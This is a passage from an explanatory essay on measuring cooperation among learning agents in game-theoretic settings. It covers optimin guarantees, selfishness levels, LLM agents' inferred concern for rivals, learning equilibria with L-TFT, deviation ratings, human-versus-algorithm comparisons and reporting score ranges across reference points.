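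Ismail proves that for every Nash equilibrium, there is an optimin that guarantees each player at least their equilibrium payoff, which he calls "super-Nash performance". Nobody can profit by deviating from an equilibrium, so each player's guarantee there equals their payoff. Either the equilibrium is itself an optimin, or some other set of strategies has better guarantees.

The traveller's dilemma shows how the guarantee can depend on the stakes. In Ismail's version, the players name whole numbers from 2 to 100, and the bonus for the lower number and the penalty for the higher one are both *r* instead of CoopEval's $2. The Nash equilibrium is still for both to name 2, however small *r* is. If both name 100, a partner gains by undercutting to any number above 100 − *r*. The lowest of these is 101 − *r*, which leaves the other player with 101 − 2*r*. At *r* = 2 the guarantee is 97, compared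 with 2 in the equilibrium. From *r* = 50 the equilibrium has the better guarantee. People in experiments likewise name high numbers when *r* is small and low ones when it is large. (Ismail writes that the guarantee at 100 rises with *r*, but by his own definition it falls.)

Two choices remain, the first being which deviations to allow. In CoopEval's version of the game, with prices from $2 to $5 and *r* = 2, both players naming $5 guarantees each of them $2 if a partner can deviate only to a single price. Both naming $2 gives the same guarantee. But a partner who randomises, usually naming $3 and occasionally $4, also earns slightly more than by naming $5, and leaves the other player with little more than $1. If such deviations count, universal cooperation is no longer an optimin.

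The other choice is which optimin point to use. In one round of chicken, two drivers who both yield guarantee themselves only 1 point each, and all three stage-game equilibria are optimin points, so the problem of choosing among equilibria returns.

Applying the idea to learned policies also requires more than a best-response search, because the profitable deviation that harms the other player most may not be the most profitable one. Ismail's example has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasts 100 rounds. A partner who defects against tit-for-tat only in the last round earns 302 instead of 300 and leaves the other player with 297, which is the guarantee Ismail states. A partner who also defects once earlier, and cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, earns 301 and leaves the other player with 296.

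### How much players would have to care

Apt and Schäfer measure the conflict in the game itself. They add *a* times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. Their measure, the selfishness level, is the smallest *a* at which some social optimum becomes a pure Nash equilibrium.

In one round of the running example, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 + 4*a*, and defecting is worth 3 + 3*a*. Cooperation is at least as good when *a* ≥ 1, so the level is 1. Since the total includes the player's own points, a player with *a* = 1 counts each of their own points twice and each of the partner's once. This matches the earlier discussion of transformed payoffs, where cooperation became worthwhile at a weight of 1/2 on the partner's points. In general, *a* corresponds to a weight of *a*/(1 + *a*) on the others' points.

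There is a shortcut. For each profitable deviation from the optimum, divide the deviator's gain by the group's loss. The largest of these ratios is the level. (If there are several optima, use the one with the lowest result, leaving out any from which a player could gain by moving to another optimum.) For CoopEval's four games this gives:

| Game | Deviator's gain | Group's loss | Selfishness level |
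|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Public goods** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Traveller's dilemma ($2 to $5)** | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| **Trust game** | 4 | 12 | 1/3 |

The trust game has the lowest required level of concern for others, but this figure is for the optimum in which the first player invests and the second keeps all 20 points. No value of *a* makes equal sharing an equilibrium, because sharing and keeping give the same total and the second player prefers to keep. A low required level therefore does not mean that players can easily reach a fair outcome.

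Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level stays the same if everyone's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or increased or decreased by the same constant. But it does depend on how one player's payoffs are scaled relative to another's. If we triple A's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the social optimum is for A to defect while B cooperates, and the level falls from 1 to 1/5. The selfishness level therefore needs no low reference point, but it still needs a measure of welfare.

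The level measures how much concern a game requires, not how much any agent has. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) estimates how much concern agents built on Google's Gemini Pro have. In one of the paper's games, two firms choose quantities *x*₁ and *x*₂, and firm 1 earns (15 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)*x*₁. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75 and earns about 28.1.

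A firm that values its rival's profit at *θ* times its own chooses the quantity at which

15 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = *θx*₂.

Yao and colleagues insert the observed quantities and solve for *θ*. Both agents started with an output of 5, where *θ* is 0. In round 2, the first agent cut its output to 4 while the second stayed at 5, which gives (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. By round 5, both produced 3.75, so *θ* was 1. In a test of how the game ends, the estimated *θ* fell to 0.6 in round 9 and to 0 in the final round.

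This game also requires a *θ* of 1. At the joint optimum, a tiny increase in one firm's output raises its own profit but barely changes total profit, so the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. Apt and Schäfer therefore give this kind of competition an infinite selfishness level.

The fall at the end suggests that *θ* does not measure a stable concern for the rival. A selfish agent that cooperates because it expects the rival to respond would produce the same numbers. The estimates are also not unique, because Yao and colleagues' model includes a second weight, *γ*, on keeping the two quantities similar. When they made the rival raise its output to 5.625, the agent produced 5. They interpret this as *θ* = 0 and *γ* = 1, but *γ* = 0 and *θ* = −0.11, which would mean slight spite toward the rival, fit equally well.

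The evidence is also weak because the paper reports few runs, and because the prompt in its other game recommended low bids as a signal of cooperation and instructed the agent to punish exploitation. When the prompt instead instructed agents to maximise only their current-round profit, they moved to the Nash equilibrium.

### Would anyone deploy a different learner?

A best-response test holds the partner's policy fixed, which is unrealistic if agents keep learning after deployment. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, treat the learning algorithm as the strategy. Each agent's principal, the person or company that deploys it, chooses an algorithm at the start, and the payoffs are what the agents then earn on average. The choices form a learning equilibrium if no principal could gain by deploying a different algorithm. The equilibrium is welfare-optimal if it also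 maximises a stated welfare measure.

Clifton and Riché built the algorithm L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat") to come close to this standard. It learns one policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards and another that minimises the partner's reward. It also tests statistically whether the partner's moves look like those of an agent learning to maximise the sum. If the test rejects this, L-TFT uses the second policy to punish the partner for one episode of 20 rounds. A setting *q*, between 0 and 1, controls how readily the test flags defection.

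They tested L-TFT against an "exploiter" that predicts the outcome of the test and defects whenever it expects to get away with it. One of their games was the running prisoner's dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The table adds the 3 points back and shows average payoffs per round over 4,000 rounds, with the first principal using L-TFT with *q* = 0.95:

| Second principal's choice | First principal | Second principal |
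|---|---|---|
| **L-TFT, *q* = 0.95** | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| **L-TFT, *q* = 0.55** | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| **Exploiter, *q* = 0.95** | 1.59 | 2.02 |

The first row has a normalised score of 0.89 but is not a learning equilibrium, because the second principal earns 0.13 points more by deploying the exploiter. With standard errors of up to 0.1, this gain could be due to chance. Both principals randomise in the equilibrium that Clifton and Riché calculate from the full table. The first expects 1.77 points and the second 1.92, so some exploitation remains even though the group score is about 0.85.

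Over longer periods, L-TFT reached mutual cooperation with every version of the exploiter, so the conclusion depends on the time horizon. It also depends on which algorithms the principals can choose, since the table covers only six.

The definition still needs a welfare measure. Clifton and Riché leave that choice open, but suggest that principals agree on one before deployment. The choice has technical consequences, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise a sum of rewards accumulated round by round, but the Nash product of two totals cannot be split into rounds.

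### Rating agents against a population

With several trained agents, a researcher can have each one play every other agent and itself, then rate them all from the resulting payoff table. The obvious rating, the average payoff, depends on how many agents of each type are in the table. For example, if the table contains always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect, with the long-run payoffs given at the start, tit-for-tat and always defect both average 1.67 points. If we add a second copy of always cooperate, always defect averages 2 and tit-for-tat only 1.75.

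In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a rating that stays the same when copies of a strategy are added. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint lottery over strategies in which no player would gain by ignoring the draw and committing to one fixed strategy. A strategy's deviation gain is the change in a player's expected payoff from committing to it, so in equilibrium it is never positive.

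Many lotteries may satisfy the condition, so the method has a rule for choosing among them. It first minimizes the largest deviation gain and fixes the ratings of the strategies that have this gain. It then repeats this for the remaining strategies until all have a rating. Each step is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The ratings are unique even if several lotteries produce them, so the researcher doesn't have to select an equilibrium by hand.

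In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the results for three populations are:

| Population | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate, always defect** | −1 | – | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat, always defect** | – | 0 | −1 |
| **All three** | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first population, committing to defection never hurts, so the only suitable lottery has both players defect. A player who commits to cooperation then loses 1 point. In the second, the lottery has both players use tit-for-tat, and a player who commits to defection loses 1 point. With all three strategies, the lottery puts half its weight on mutual tit-for-tat and half on mutual defection.

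Always defect thus drops from the best rating to the worst when tit-for-tat replaces always cooperate, although its behaviour stays the same. Adding copies of an agent already in the population does not affect the ratings, but adding or removing a distinct type of agent can change them greatly. A rating of 0 does not indicate cooperation, because defectors received it in one population and reciprocators in another.

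Marris and colleagues used deviation ratings to improve a population of eight random policies per player, repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter with new ones. In a mixed-motive negotiation game, this brought the population closer to equilibrium, while selection by average payoff did not. The players' average payoff fell about equally under both methods. Deviation ratings are therefore more useful for finding strategies that hold up against a given population than for measuring how much the players gain from cooperation.

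### People as the reference

Researchers can also compare how much agents and people cooperate in the same game. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player earned 50 for exploiting a cooperator, 12 for being exploited and 25 under mutual defection. The versions combined three rewards *R* for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors.

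For each version, they trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms that remembered one round, and then measured cooperation over 1,000 rounds with learning switched off. The human data for eight versions came from earlier experiments. For the other four they recruited 240 participants, who played several games against changing partners for real money. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with people first:

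| Discount factor | *R* = 32 | *R* = 40 | *R* = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| **0.75** | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.4 | 68 / 31 |
| **0.90** | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| **0.95** | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The comparison probably understates the gap, because the human figures include people's first attempts at the game, while the algorithms had finished training.

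The algorithms' cooperation also depends on their training settings. When they explored about fifty times as much, their cooperation rate rose to 2 to 4 percentage points above people's in the two versions with a discount factor of 0.95 and *R* of at least 40, but at *R* = 32 with the same discount factor, it fell from 38 to about 8 per cent. When Kasberger and colleagues put the algorithms in groups of ten and changed their partners between games, as in the human experiments, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent in all but two versions.

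People mostly cooperated by playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or close variants. Algorithms with fixed partners often learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, a rule that people never used. Two players who follow this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

These players cooperate in half of their moves and have a normalised score of 0.5 for any value of *R*. Players who take turns exploiting each other cooperate just as often but score 0.86 when *R* is 32 and 0.26 when it is 48, so we cannot treat the cooperation rates in the table as scores.

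Researchers can compare agents with human players without choosing an equilibrium, and the comparison is easy to explain to people outside the field. But they have to choose which people to use, how experienced those people are, what the stakes are and how players are matched. The human cooperation rates in the table range from 8 to 89 per cent, so a claim that agents cooperate "at human level" means little unless it specifies the exact game.

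### Reporting a range

If several references are defensible, a study can report the score for each of them. Suppose two players each choose high, medium or low effort. The table gives the payoff of the player on the left, and the game is symmetric:

| | Other: high | Other: medium | Other: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Medium** | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| **Low** | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both players choosing low effort is an equilibrium, with 2 points each, and so is both choosing medium effort, with 4 points each. A mixed equilibrium in between gives each player 2.5. The social optimum is for both to choose high effort, with 6 points each, but this is not a stage-game equilibrium because either player could get 7 by switching to medium.

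Two agents trained with algorithm X earn 5.5 and 3.5 points a round. Two agents trained with algorithm Y earn 4.2 each. Using the worst and best stage-game equilibria as the low reference, as the prices of anarchy and stability do, gives four scores for each pair:

| Welfare measure | Low reference | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of payoffs** | Both low | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| **Sum of payoffs** | Both medium | 0.25 | 0.10 |
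| **Worst-off player** | Both low | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| **Worst-off player** | Both medium | −0.25 | 0.10 |

If cooperation is scored by the sum of payoffs, X ranks above Y whichever equilibrium is the low reference point. Changing that reference point, like changing the ceiling, can reverse the order only when scores are averaged over several games. If the score uses the worst-off player's payoff instead, Y ranks above X with either equilibrium. The ranking therefore depends on how much inequality matters, which further work on the equilibria won't determine.

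Readers need the separate rows as well as the ends of the range, because overlapping ranges can hide a consistent ranking. By the sum, X's scores run from 0.25 to 0.63 and Y's from 0.10 to 0.55, but X is ahead in both rows. The range reflects only the choice of references, so the variation between training runs needs its own confidence interval.

Researchers still have to decide which equilibria and welfare measures to include in the table. Including an equilibrium that no learner would plausibly reach widens the range without adding information about the agents, and leaving out an inconvenient measure can hide a reversal. Researchers should therefore fix the list before they see the results.
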